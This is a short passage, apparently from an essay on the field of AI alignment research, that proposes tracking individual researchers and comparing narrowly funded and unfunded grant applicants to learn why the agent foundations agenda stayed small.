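Data on individual researchers would be the most informative. If agent foundations stayed small because newcomers went elsewhere, the researchers who were publishing on it in 2020 should mostly still be working on it. If it went out of fashion, many of them should have left for newer subjects without publishing a reason to doubt agent foundations. A grant programme with more good applicants than money could provide a cleaner test of the promoters' influence. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won funding for a named agenda with those who narrowly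 missed it, and see who was still working on it three years after the grants ended.
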